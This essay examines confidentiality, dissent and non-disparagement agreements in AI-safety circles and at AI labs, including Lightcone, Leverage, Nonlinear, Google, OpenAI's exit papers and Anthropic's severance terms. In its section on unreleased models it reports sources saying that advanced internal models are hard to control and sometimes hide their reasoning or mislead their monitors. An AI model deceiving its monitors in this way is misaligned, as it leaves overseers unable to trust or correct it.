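In 2025 a dispute over Lightcone Infrastructure concerned whether a request for secrecy binds someone who has already heard the secret. Mikhail Samin, a past donor, was discussing a shared project with Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, and mentioned a third party's plans. He hoped that Habryka and the third party would cooperate, and didn't know how badly they got on. Afterwards he messaged Habryka asking him not to act on the information except to coordinate with the third party. Habryka replied a week later, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". Samin (2025), in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, took this as a reason to be wary of Habryka. He thought that even an adversary should be able to share the information cooperation requires without ending up worse off. He exempted information about wrongdoing, which he thought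 people should pass on.

Habryka disputed much of this in the comments on the post, now titled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. He said he had followed the short reply with about 3,000 words of explanation. If someone asks him to keep something confidential after telling him about it, he agrees if he would have agreed beforehand. If he would have refused, the other person can offer him something in return. Otherwise he uses his judgement and tries to respect their wishes when that isn't much of a burden. He had told Samin that he would not make the information public. But he understood the request as a ban on ever using what he had learned against the third party's interests, and he didn't see how to plan for his own organisation while ignoring something he knew. Samin replied that he had asked only that Habryka not deliberately use the information to do harm.

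Habryka and Samin disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. Habryka wrote that he might have kept the matter private if Samin had admitted the imposition and owed him a small favour, though he doubted that this would have worked at the time. Samin answered, "This would've worked!" By both accounts Habryka never used the information against the third party, so the complaint was that he reserved the right to do so.

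Habryka broke no promise, because nobody had made one. His rule also protects listeners from people who would tell them things to restrict what they can do. But it made one commenter slightly more wary of talking in front of him, since a careless remark could no longer be easily fixed afterwards. Habryka would probably accept this, because he blames confidentiality for most of the major failures around him in recent years and wants refusals to be normal. A colleague said he keeps many secrets, including some that nobody explicitly asked him to keep. Readers voted the post down to −60, but it also attacked Lightcone's spending and its willingness to rent its venue to AI labs at a high price, so the score doesn't reflect only their view of the request.

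### Promises that protect people who do harm

Raemon once agreed to keep a conversation confidential, and the man he was talking to then told stories in which someone had harmed themselves after dealing with him. Other people later had bad experiences with the man, but several had made similar promises and so struggled to compare notes, even though he had told others much of the same information without conditions. Raemon eventually revealed part of what he knew. He considered this a real loss of integrity, but thought that keeping quiet would have been untrustworthy in another way.

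He now warns people in advance that he may carefully share some of what they say if he comes to believe it is part of a pattern of manipulation that is harming people. When he is unsure, he first consults a trusted adviser and reveals as little as possible. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly let lawyers reveal a client's confidence to prevent a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to do substantial financial damage, if the client is using the lawyer's services to commit it. Catholic priests, by contrast, must keep the secrets of confession even if they go to jail for it. One of Raemon's readers defended that kind of guarantee, arguing that abuse victims who blame themselves, for example, may not talk without it, and that a listener can't easily tell them from a manipulator.

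The case of Leverage Research tested the exception on a larger scale. Leverage began in 2011 under Geoff Anders as a group that studied psychology, partly by examining its own members' beliefs and motives. It involved about 40 people when it broke up in 2019. They left under an "Ecosystem Dissolution Information Arrangement", which covered what to share with outsiders. Leverage described it as more a social understanding than a legal contract. On 13 October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on Medium. She described insularity, large imbalances of power, members' fear of "demons", and psychological harm that outlasted her time there.

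Before Curzi wrote, an outsider with a close friend in the group broke a private agreement to keep quiet about it, because she wanted somebody's opinion on whether what she had seen was normal. She passed on perhaps three to five sentences. When she confessed, the friend said that trusting her had damaged other relationships, regretted not having lied to her from the start, and ended the friendship. The outsider still thought she had done the right thing, but having lost a friend over it, she didn't blame others who had kept quiet.

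Former members disagreed about the group and its secrecy. One found its information policy looser than the agreements he had signed at ordinary companies, since it allowed personal blogs and let staff share research piecemeal without approval. Another praised the research and wrote that the break-up itself had badly hurt people who relied on the group for friends and a livelihood. Anders responded to Curzi with a letter of sympathy and offered to pay for therapy. Leverage has since shrunk to about five people. According to LessWrong's *Leverage Research* page, Leverage says it has introduced clear reporting lines, separated work from private life and become much more public.

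An agreement that nobody could enforce in court may still have kept people quiet. Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism had worked together, and commenters wondered whether a legal contract prevented the two organisations from talking about each other. When a commenter asked Anders, he said there was no such contract, only each organisation's internal rules.

### Criticism by name

When private warnings fail, members of the community may publicly criticise a person or organisation by name. The critic collects first-hand accounts and documents, shows the subject a draft, conceals the identity of frightened sources and posts the result on a forum, where anyone can reply. In 2023, for example, pseudonymous critics of Conjecture sent the company their draft, asked several experienced researchers for comments and published the company's response alongside their own text. They also accused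 its chief executive of misrepresenting the company to funders and officials, but withheld the details at their sources' request. They acknowledged that withholding them left Conjecture with little of substance to answer.

Such unspecific charges caused an argument in *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, the LessWrong thread about Curzi's essay. One participant wrote that "it has been alleged" that leaders of another rationalist organisation had tolerated serious harm. Another replied that an allegation needs an accuser, because otherwise people can repeat it forever and nobody can settle it. He pointed to the organisation's public statement, which admitted failures but denied that its leaders had known. His standard, which Curzi met by signing her name, protects the accused from rumour but is hardest to meet for people with the most to fear.

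The Nonlinear dispute was mainly about how long a critic must wait for the other side's evidence. Nonlinear was a small organisation that helped to start AI safety projects, and its founders lived and travelled with their staff. Ben Pace of Lightcone spent months looking into it, mainly by interviewing two former workers whom he called Alice and Chloe, and published his findings on 7 September 2023. The workers described very low cash pay, isolation and pressure not to speak badly of the founders. Pace told readers that he had searched for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture. He also paid each woman $5,000. Before publication the founders asked for another week to gather evidence and threatened to sue for libel if he did not wait, but he published anyway.

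Pace and his colleagues had reasons not to wait. The sources feared retaliation, a delay would have given the founders more time to put pressure on them, and giving in to a threat of legal action would have encouraged others to make one. Nonlinear could also reply at once on the same forum, which the subject of a newspaper article usually can't do. But the blogger TracingWoodgrains argued in *Effective Aspersions* (December 2023) that Pace had abandoned basic fairness, because a week's delay was a small request after months of collecting accusations and Pace had known that evidence against some of his claims was on its way.

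Nonlinear published its full rebuttal in December, three months after the accusations. The company disputed most of them, valued the workers' pay and expenses together far above the cash salary, and included screenshots. Alice had said that nobody would fetch her vegan food when she was ill with Covid, and Nonlinear produced messages about getting her some. A week would have been long enough to produce those messages, though not the whole rebuttal. Pace could have used the time to check the claims that documents could settle, and asked his sources whether they could bear the wait. The rebuttal cannot settle how two people felt about living with their employers, and readers still disagree about it.

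### What critics risk

Many people in these circles share friends, funders and employers. Several critics of Leverage stayed anonymous for this reason, including BayAreaHuman, who published a list of facts about the group and wrote that people feared "serious personal repercussions" for adding to it. Another critic had posted anonymously for years, including a post about the group in 2018, to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved. Soon after first commenting openly, this critic received an email reporting that Anders suspected them of having written the 2018 post. Someone else recalled that organisers had at first rejected her from a conference because she was on a list of people who might speak ill of Leverage.

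In early 2023 a newcomer to the LessWrong team, who had just moved to Berkeley, wrote that he kept meeting people who held back criticism for fear of annoying an important funder. He thought they overestimated the danger and underestimated how much their silence damaged everyone else's understanding. He argued that others can respond to a funder punishing an accurate critic only if they have seen both the criticism and the punishment. He suggested supporting people who suffer for careful criticism, perhaps with prizes awarded afterwards. He admitted that he could easily go back to a software job if he upset every funder in the field, and that many others couldn't.

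One reader had agreed with him until an organisation devoted to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority, rejected their job application because they didn't believe in longtermism strongly enough. The reader found the rejection fair and kind, but now thought that people who feared for their own job prospects had been more right than they seemed. This is weak evidence of retaliation, since any organisation with a mission prefers people who share it. But someone who needs work in a small field may keep quiet whether or not such rejections are retaliation.

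Funders also hold back their opinions. Participants in the thread about Curzi's essay described organisations that have a poor reputation among insiders, which newcomers never hear about. One thought it would be better to criticise these organisations publicly, because a group that grantmakers silently avoid can't respond to the criticism or improve. A former guest manager of a grant fund replied that there were too few grantmakers to write explanations, and that fewer people would apply to a fund that published its reasons for rejecting applicants.

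Lightcone had unusual power over Samin, because it runs the forum where he published his criticism and a conference venue that much of the community uses. A friend worried that Habryka could read private messages on LessWrong, and Habryka answered that staff look at them only when a participant reports a conversation as spam. Samin's post stayed up, but he says Lightcone then banned him from the venue and put him on a list it shares with organisers of other people's events. He could understand a ban from Lightcone's own events, given how their dealings had gone, but objected that people who openly misrepresent the community in bad faith can still attend. Other critics may notice the ban, whatever Lightcone's reasons for it.

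The amount of criticism an organisation attracts is therefore a poor guide to its conduct. Within days of Curzi's essay, the former researcher's critical account of MIRI appeared on LessWrong and soon had more than three times as many comments. Someone with close friends in both circles was sure that Leverage had done wider and worse psychological harm. She noticed that staff of MIRI and its sister organisation were discussing their failures at length, while Leverage's employees had only defended its reputation in comparable threads. Others pointed out that far more people had dealt with MIRI and its sister organisation, which would also produce more comments.

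## Getting disagreement stated inside the organisation

Most disagreement at work never becomes public criticism, because the person who disagrees tells nobody who could act on it. Even someone not bound by a promise or contract may decide that speaking up isn't worth it. Researchers have studied this decision for decades, mostly in ordinary companies.

### Why staff stay silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries whether they had ever felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Thirty-four had felt unable to raise something they considered important, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about a colleague or manager who was bad at the job. About a third had also kept quiet about faulty procedures or ideas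 for improving them, and one man at a nonprofit said staff there generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research.

In research on employee silence by Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison of NYU Stern, the reason participants gave most often for staying silent was fear that others would see them as complainers, which would damage relationships they valued. The third most common was that speaking up would make no difference. All 40 participants were part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, so it may have attracted people with experiences they wanted to share.

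Silence can also spread through a whole organisation. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) set out a theory of how this happens. Many managers feel threatened by criticism from below, and some also assume that staff are self-interested, that top management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. They therefore rarely ask for opinions, and when someone objects to a reorganisation, they assume she is protecting her own position. Staff compare notes and conclude, sometimes wrongly, that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In a shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, the researchers imagine an employee who disagrees openly and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues may assume that she was passed over for disagreeing, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. Because staff stay quiet, managers hear no objections and assume there is consensus.

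People also follow rules about speaking up that they rarely examine. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, began with interviews at a large technology company, more than 230 according to Edmondson's account in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. They then ran surveys, which showed that the beliefs they had found in the interviews were common and helped to explain silence. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five they measured. Employees believed that the boss would take criticism of a project personally, that they needed solid data or a solution before saying anything, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass him, and that speaking up would have bad consequences for them. The rule about solid data is a particular obstacle in AI safety, where a worry often concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

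Edmondson's earlier research suggests that leaders can do something about this. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In one hospital, she had found large differences between teams. A nurse on one team said that because the drugs were toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another said, "You get put on trial!" In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Those with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did so tended to perform better. The study can't rule out that success makes people feel safe. But if safety varies this much between teams, an invitation from the top, such as Anthropic's encouragement to "argue with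 Dario", may do little for someone whose own team leader punishes bad news.

### Appointed dissenters

An organisation whose staff won't volunteer objections can order someone to make them. From 1587, the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, argue against each proposed saint. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned objections work as well as real disagreement and tested this in two experiments, which she recounts in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

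In the first experiment, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to pay an injured person. All of them favoured a low sum. Each then read messages that seemed to come from the others but were written by the experimenters. Two of the others agreed with her, and in some groups the third argued for a much higher sum. The third person's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for them. Afterwards, participants who thought the dissent was real listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for their original view.

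In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) asked groups to solve a management problem and compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group didn't know the first advocate's real view, knew that the second disagreed with what she was arguing, and knew that the third agreed with it. Only the real dissenter led participants to produce more and better solutions. Even the advocate known to believe her arguments had no significant effect. Nemeth's explanation is that people see no courage in someone who is playing a part, and can't hope to change her mind.

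These were short laboratory sessions, and Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas rather than whether a group decided correctly. An appointed critic may still be useful in other ways, such as making sure somebody looks for the weak points in a proposal.

Real dissent can help even when it is mistaken. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*) that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger frees others to think differently even if she is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that dissent improved groups' decisions on problems where each member holds different pieces of the evidence and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Labs that divide information among secret projects create many problems of this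 kind.

### Heard politely and ignored

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw what he called the domestication of dissenters over the Vietnam War (Thomson, 1968, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*). When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts of his own, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to speak his piece. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given the case for peace a full hearing. The escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove".

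Ball was in much the same position as Nemeth's advocate who believed her own case. His colleagues knew he meant his objections, but they had given him a role and could treat what he said as routine. Thomson conceded that things might have gone wrong faster if Ball had kept quiet.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. Officials repeatedly let one matter pass to have influence on the next, because losing access to powerful people seemed worse than losing any single argument. This also kept them from resigning in protest. The White House gave its doubters public relations work, because they were thought best at soothing critics. Thomson's most senior colleague on East Asia, who doubted the war, spent three-quarters of his working days on this work. Thomson's own job included meeting members of Women's Strike for Peace to keep them away from busy policymakers.

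This is one insider's account of a war he had come to oppose, but a former OpenAI employee who responded to the passage on a forum recognised the pattern from his time there. He thought his colleagues would describe him as outspoken, yet he had often held back things that seemed true and important because he feared losing credibility. In his experience, dissenters stated their criticisms in a polite, reserved form, and the others listened patiently, then found a reason to proceed as planned. He didn't know of an easy solution, but thought regular anonymous surveys might help.

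### Open channels and the size of the company

Lightcone's rule that staff write in open Slack channels makes disagreement more routine, since a doubt is just another message in a record everyone can see. Under its guidelines, anyone unsure how to proceed should post three or four paragraphs on where the project stands, on the theory that someone will probably respond. Conversation leaves no such record, so at least two team members should attend important meetings with outsiders. If an outsider wants to tell one employee a secret, the employee should ask to share it with a colleague.

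According to the guidelines, oversharing is almost impossible, because their author could still skim everything if the whole team wrote all day. That is true only of a small team. The number of pairs among *n* people is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so four people form 6 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. Reading time grows too, and the last column below shows how long one person would take to read everything if each colleague wrote 500 words a day and she read 250 words a minute.

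| People | Pairs | Daily reading for each person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 38 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3 hours 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 33 hours |

When OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 people in a year, the number of possible pairs of colleagues rose about ninefold. Past a few dozen people, staff have to choose what to read, and an objection in an open channel may reach nobody who can act on it. It is also read by people who don't know the writer or the background. *The Rise of Transparency* describes how a chief executive's idle remark can send a team off on an unimportant project, and how a justified exception in someone's pay can upset people who don't know the reason for it. Keeping records also carries a legal risk. When one reader of Lightcone's guidelines proposed recording every meeting, others pointed out that opponents in a lawsuit could demand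 the recordings.

AI tools can now search and summarise far more messages than a person can read. Pike, whose firm sells such a tool, expects this to make companies more open, because an open company gives the tools more to work with. But the tools don't make it easier to write candidly in front of 3,000 colleagues, and they help leakers find things.

### Disagree and commit

Companies also need a way to end an argument. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel, described one in *High Output Management* (1983): free discussion, then a clear decision, then full support from everyone, including those who still think the decision is wrong. Amazon's leadership principle "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit" requires leaders to challenge decisions they disagree with, even when this is uncomfortable, and to commit fully once a decision is made.

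The promise to commit makes it easier to disagree, because a manager need not fear that an objector will obstruct the work afterwards. It also saves time. In his 2016 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, described doubting a television project that his team wanted to make. He told them that he disagreed but would commit, and they went ahead without having to convince him.

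In that example the boss gave way, which did his subordinates no harm. But a boss who uses the phrase on his staff can demand commitment before any real discussion, and later treat a fresh objection as disloyalty even when it rests on new evidence. The rule also suits reversible decisions. A company can cancel a television series that fails, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them. An objector who thinks a release is dangerous or immoral can't honestly give it full support. One partial remedy is to record, along with the decision, what evidence would reopen it, so that the objector's commitment has a limit.

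### Dissent in writing and anonymous polls

Asking for written views before a meeting protects people from majority pressure, as long as nobody sees the others' answers until all are in. It also helps people who argue badly in front of a group. Whoever makes the decision can then reply in writing to the strongest objection, which is harder than just acknowledging it.

The US State Department has had a permanent version, the Dissent Channel, since 1971, created because doubts about Vietnam had been silenced. Any diplomat can use it to send a policy objection to the department's leaders, who must reply and may not punish the sender. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge military strikes against the Syrian government. The memo leaked to the press and the policy did not change. The channel guaranteed that somebody would read and answer the objection, as had happened with Ball's.

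Anonymous polls suit beliefs that many people hold but few will state. Someone who learns that 40% of her colleagues share her doubt can see that the majority is not unanimous. Morrison and Milliken recommend that companies provide anonymous ways of raising problems. However, Before the Meeting's *Conviction by Proxy*, a blog post that promotes its own method of collecting anonymous views, concedes that an anonymous objection can look to a group much like one from a devil's advocate. Nobody can question the person who raised it or watch her stand by it. In a team of five, colleagues can often guess who wrote what. A poll is therefore better at showing how many people are worried than why, and someone still has to argue the case in her own name.

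### Question sessions, leaks and need-to-know at Google

For years, Google's staff could question its top executives directly at a weekly meeting called TGIF. Employees voted on which questions to ask (9to5Google, 2019), so executives could not easily avoid a popular but awkward one. This method depends on the answers staying inside the company, because executives who expect to read their words in the newspaper will say only what they would tell the press. In November 2019 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the meeting monthly and limited it to product and business strategy. He told staff that it was no longer working and cited a "coordinated effort to share our conversations outside of the company after every TGIF", according to a Washington Post report carried by NDTV.

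Google tightened its rules on documents at about the same time. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, argued in an internal newsletter that the company had grown too big to let workers open nearly any document. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Workforce Feels Strains of Culture War* (2019) quotes him as saying that it was harder to give more than 100,000 people "the full context on everything". He also warned staff that they could be fired for opening "need to know" documents without permission. When BuzzFeed News asked about the warning for *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*, he said that Google typically dismissed people only for intentional violations that led to leaks, risks to users' privacy or harm to colleagues.

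Walker's argument fits the arithmetic above, but some of his colleagues found it insulting. One engineering manager called his note "arrogant and infantilizing", according to Fortune (2019), and wrote that the policy removed a form of trust that gave people a reason to work there. Programmers built a tool that let employees email Walker automatically each time they opened any document. An employee quoted in Fox News' *Google exec's email is viewed as a scare tactic* thought the rules would have made it much harder to organise two large protests the year before, the walkout over sexual misconduct and the campaign against Project Maven. Project Maven was a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, which Google then chose not to renew.

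Later that November, Google dismissed four employees for what it called violations of its data-security policies. De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher (2019), in *Google Fires 4 Employees for Violating Data Security*, reported that critics called the dismissals retaliation for protesting. When a company decides for itself which documents are need-to-know, the same act can break a security rule and be part of a protest, so other staff can't tell which of the two the company punished.

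The closing of Google's internal forums is less well documented. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that the company learned from the protest to "crack down on internal communication". She said it shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and "it is harder to organize internally now". Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, and Nolan had left before most of this could have happened.

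In August 2019 Google introduced rules for internal discussion and moderators to enforce them. A spokesperson cited "a year of increased incivility on our internal platforms" in Axios' *Google curbs politics at work with new guidelines* (2019). The rules discouraged long political arguments at work but still allowed staff to "respectfully question and debate the company's activities", according to Personnel Today's *Google releases strict guidelines on employee communications*. Google hasn't publicly explained why it closed the social network Laura Nolan mentioned. If she meant Currents, the workplace successor to the failed Google+, Google retired it for all customers in 2023, so the closure may have had little to do with protest.

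Organising at Google seems to have become harder. When Google signed another Pentagon contract in 2026, a Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had not heard of the deal or the open letter against it, because the company had said so little internally. The letter gathered about 1,000 signatures, compared with several thousand in 2018. Laura Nolan also gave other reasons, including layoffs that have weakened employees' bargaining power. Fear of losing their jobs may have discouraged employees more than the loss of the forums did.

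### The debates over unreleased models

In November 2026 a disagreement about whether to release the most powerful AI models became public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. According to the sources, the models have become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading version of it.

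Some of the objectors want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an argument against the first group that the second would accept. The spokesperson said the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Inc. Russia reports that on 18 November, six days before the Axios article, OpenAI announced temporary halts to some training and a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra while it brought the model up to its safety standards.

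Leaders at both companies have publicly said things much like the objections. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A company can share its critics' worries and still carry on as before, as the White House did with Ball. The delays suggest the companies are doing more than sharing the worries, since delays set them back against their rivals, but nobody outside can tell whether staff objections caused the delays or test results would have led to them anyway.

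Outsiders also can't tell how common the objections are. The two companies employ thousands of people, Axios's sources include some who don't work at either, and the most worried people have the most reason to call a reporter. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. An anonymous poll at each company, with the results published to its staff, would show both executives and objectors how many employees agree.

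### Signs of failure

Dissent is probably not working if it never changes a decision. Most objections should fail, since many are mistaken and some contradict one another, but over a year or two a few ought to delay a project, add a condition or stop something. A company can check by listing the objections to its major decisions and recording what happened to each. It also has to count the objectors, because a fall in complaints can be a bad sign. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists the routine failure to act on suggestions among the managerial practices most often tied to silence, so if a company ignores its critics, fewer of them may speak up. In Thomson's account, two other signs of failure are that the same person raises the same objection at every meeting and everyone takes it with good humour, and that the company's doubters spend more time reassuring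 outsiders than advising the people who decide.

It is a bad sign when leaders first learn of an objection from the press. They may respond by looking for the leaker and restricting access to documents. Restricting access protects real secrets, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to raise the next objection internally. Before doing that, leaders could find out whether anyone had raised the same objection internally, with whom, and what answer they got. If nobody had, leaders could ask the managers closest to the work why, and those managers' staff may need an anonymous way to answer the same question.

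## Writing confidentiality and non-disparagement terms

An employee who loses an argument inside a company can leave and continue it in public, unless she has signed a contract that forbids it. She may have signed one with other paperwork on her first day, or in return for money when she left. Most of these contracts combine the same few terms.

| Term | What it protects | Whom it can silence |
|---|---|---|
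| Definition of confidential information | Trade secrets, customers' data, unreleased products | Anyone who learned something at work and can't tell whether it counts |
| Duration | Secrets that stay valuable after the employee leaves | Former staff, for a few years or for life |
| Non-disparagement | The company's standing with customers, investors and recruits | Critics, even those who use only public facts |
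| Ban on revealing the agreement | The company's position when it bargains with the next leaver | Anyone who wants to compare terms or explain her silence |
| Carve-out for protected disclosures | Reports that the law shields | People whose worry falls outside it, such as a lawful but dangerous project |
| Arbitration | The privacy of both sides | Other staff with the same complaint, who never hear of the case |
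| Payment | The leaver, who gets something for her promise | People who can't afford to turn it down |

How much an NDA restricts depends mostly on how it defines confidential information. A careful definition names categories, such as source code and training methods, and excludes information that is public or that the employee learned elsewhere. If the definition carelessly covers everything about the company's business, even the closure of a safety team would be confidential. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c in 2024, one participant had signed OpenAI's NDAs at least three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk at its office, and found them reasonable because they let people discuss anything they learned in other ways. Another replied that the agreements for full-time staff seemed much broader, and that many people who had signed NDAs were so unsure of the law that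 they said almost nothing about the company.

A ban on revealing the agreement also misleads outsiders, who can't tell a former employee with no complaints from one who has sold the right to complain. Both participants thought that a secret non-disparagement agreement should rule people out of some jobs in AI safety, and one specified jobs in which others would take the person's silence about a company as a good sign. Someone suggested that members list their NDAs on their public profiles, and one person did so at once. A sceptic answered that the duties people put in writing often aren't the ones that matter most.

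Under an arbitration term, a private decision-maker settles disputes instead of a court. This keeps embarrassing details about either side out of the newspapers, but an employee also can't find out whether an arbitrator has already refused to enforce the clause she signed. Since 2022, US law has let people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court despite such a term, though they may still sign a confidential settlement. After a former DeepMind employee published an open letter about harassment, Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, urged the company to drop confidentiality clauses from harassment settlements. She accepted that this might hurt its reputation for a while, but thought that concern for corporate image had protected senior harassers for too long.

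British and American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return. Severance pay that the company didn't owe can count, but something the employee already owns normally can't.

### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. According to her report, which Willison quotes on his software blog, the agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

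People who knew startup contracts found this hard to believe. A participant in simeon_c's thread assumed that the leavers meant unvested equity, which anyone loses by quitting, but later corrected this and called OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". Business Insider quoted Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, calling a threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". Startup employees often accept lower salaries in exchange for shares, so the threat was to part of their pay.

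OpenAI gave its staff almost no warning that leavers would be banned from criticising it. The employment contract mentioned only that leavers must sign a "general release" to keep their equity, according to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a lawyer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lawyers usually take that phrase to mean giving up the right to sue over anything that happened during the job, but the release OpenAI gave leavers also contained the ban. The lawyer doubted that the ban was enforceable, because staff had never agreed to it and got nothing new in return. The lawyer was relying on press reports and didn't practise in California, and OpenAI dropped the terms before any court tested the argument.

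Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity, and in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one departing employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company warned him that he might be unable to take part in future tender offers, which are sales a private company arranges so that shareholders can sell their shares for cash. Without tender offers, the shares are hard to sell.

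Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He wrote in the LessWrong thread that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed to a reader that this total included the equity. Time later put the equity at about $2 million. If so, the family had at most about $350,000 without it, so he was risking more than five times everything else they owned. The New York Times reported about $1.7 million, which would have left them with at most $300,000.

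In return he kept the right to decide later. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was a little afraid of media attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined also still applied. simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work repay part of his loss to encourage others. Another participant thought the money would be better spent on a lawsuit, because a court ruling would reassure every former employee, including those who had never heard of the fund, and would not reward OpenAI for its behaviour.

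On a Saturday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the first report by writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he hadn't known about the threat. The following Wednesday, Vox published incorporation papers for the company that held OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023. The papers gave that company almost arbitrary power to take equity back, and Altman had signed them. Even if he didn't read every passage, he must have had some notice of the terms.

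OpenAI then backed down. In a statement reproduced by Windows Central, it said that it had never taken away vested equity and never would, even from people who hadn't signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee, so it makes some sense to let the two sides settle it. But senior people, who tend to know the most, are probably the most likely to have negotiated one.

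*OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on LessWrong from that month, called for OpenAI to go further by using a standard release of claims, letting everyone at least acknowledge their NDAs, and promising in writing that they could sell in every future tender offer. The last demand closes a gap, because a company that never takes anyone's shares can still punish critics by preventing them from selling.

### Anthropic and the startup defence

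At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, wrote on LessWrong that he was confident, from private information he couldn't share, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise it and never to mention the promise. Several current and former employees replied that nobody had ever offered them such an agreement.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in early July that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied the terms to vested equity. He said it had been removing them since 1 June because it had come to think that using them routinely conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so, he said, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also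 said the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. The employees' denials were consistent with his account, since most people who leave a company voluntarily get no severance agreement.

McCandlish called the severance terms standard, and among startups they are. The company pays a departing employee money it doesn't owe her, and both sides stop arguing. A small firm can lose an investor or an important recruit over one angry account, and may be unable to answer it without disclosing private facts about its author. If the clause is mutual, it also stops her old managers from disparaging her to her next employer. If she refuses to sign, she loses only the extra money, whereas OpenAI's departing employees stood to lose what they had already earned.

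People who had relied on Anthropic's reputation for openness found this unsatisfying. Anthropic had presented itself as the lab that would be frank about danger, and outsiders relied partly on former employees to judge whether it was. If Anthropic had paid some of them to keep quiet, and some of those believed they couldn't say so, then outsiders couldn't infer much from any former employee's silence. The complaint would be weak against an accounting software company, whose customers don't depend on former staff to learn whether the product is dangerous.

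After Anthropic made an exception for safety concerns, a reader asked whether it would still enforce the old agreements on other subjects, and if so why, given that it now thought them wrong. Releasing everyone completely would have been simpler, because a former employee who wants to criticise the company's lobbying, or the way it treats people who disagree with it, has to guess whether Anthropic would call that a safety concern.

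### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later, contracts at Google DeepMind in London raised the problem again, this time with a clause that covered people who had never received severance. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes her resignation in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. On 21 October she told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life".

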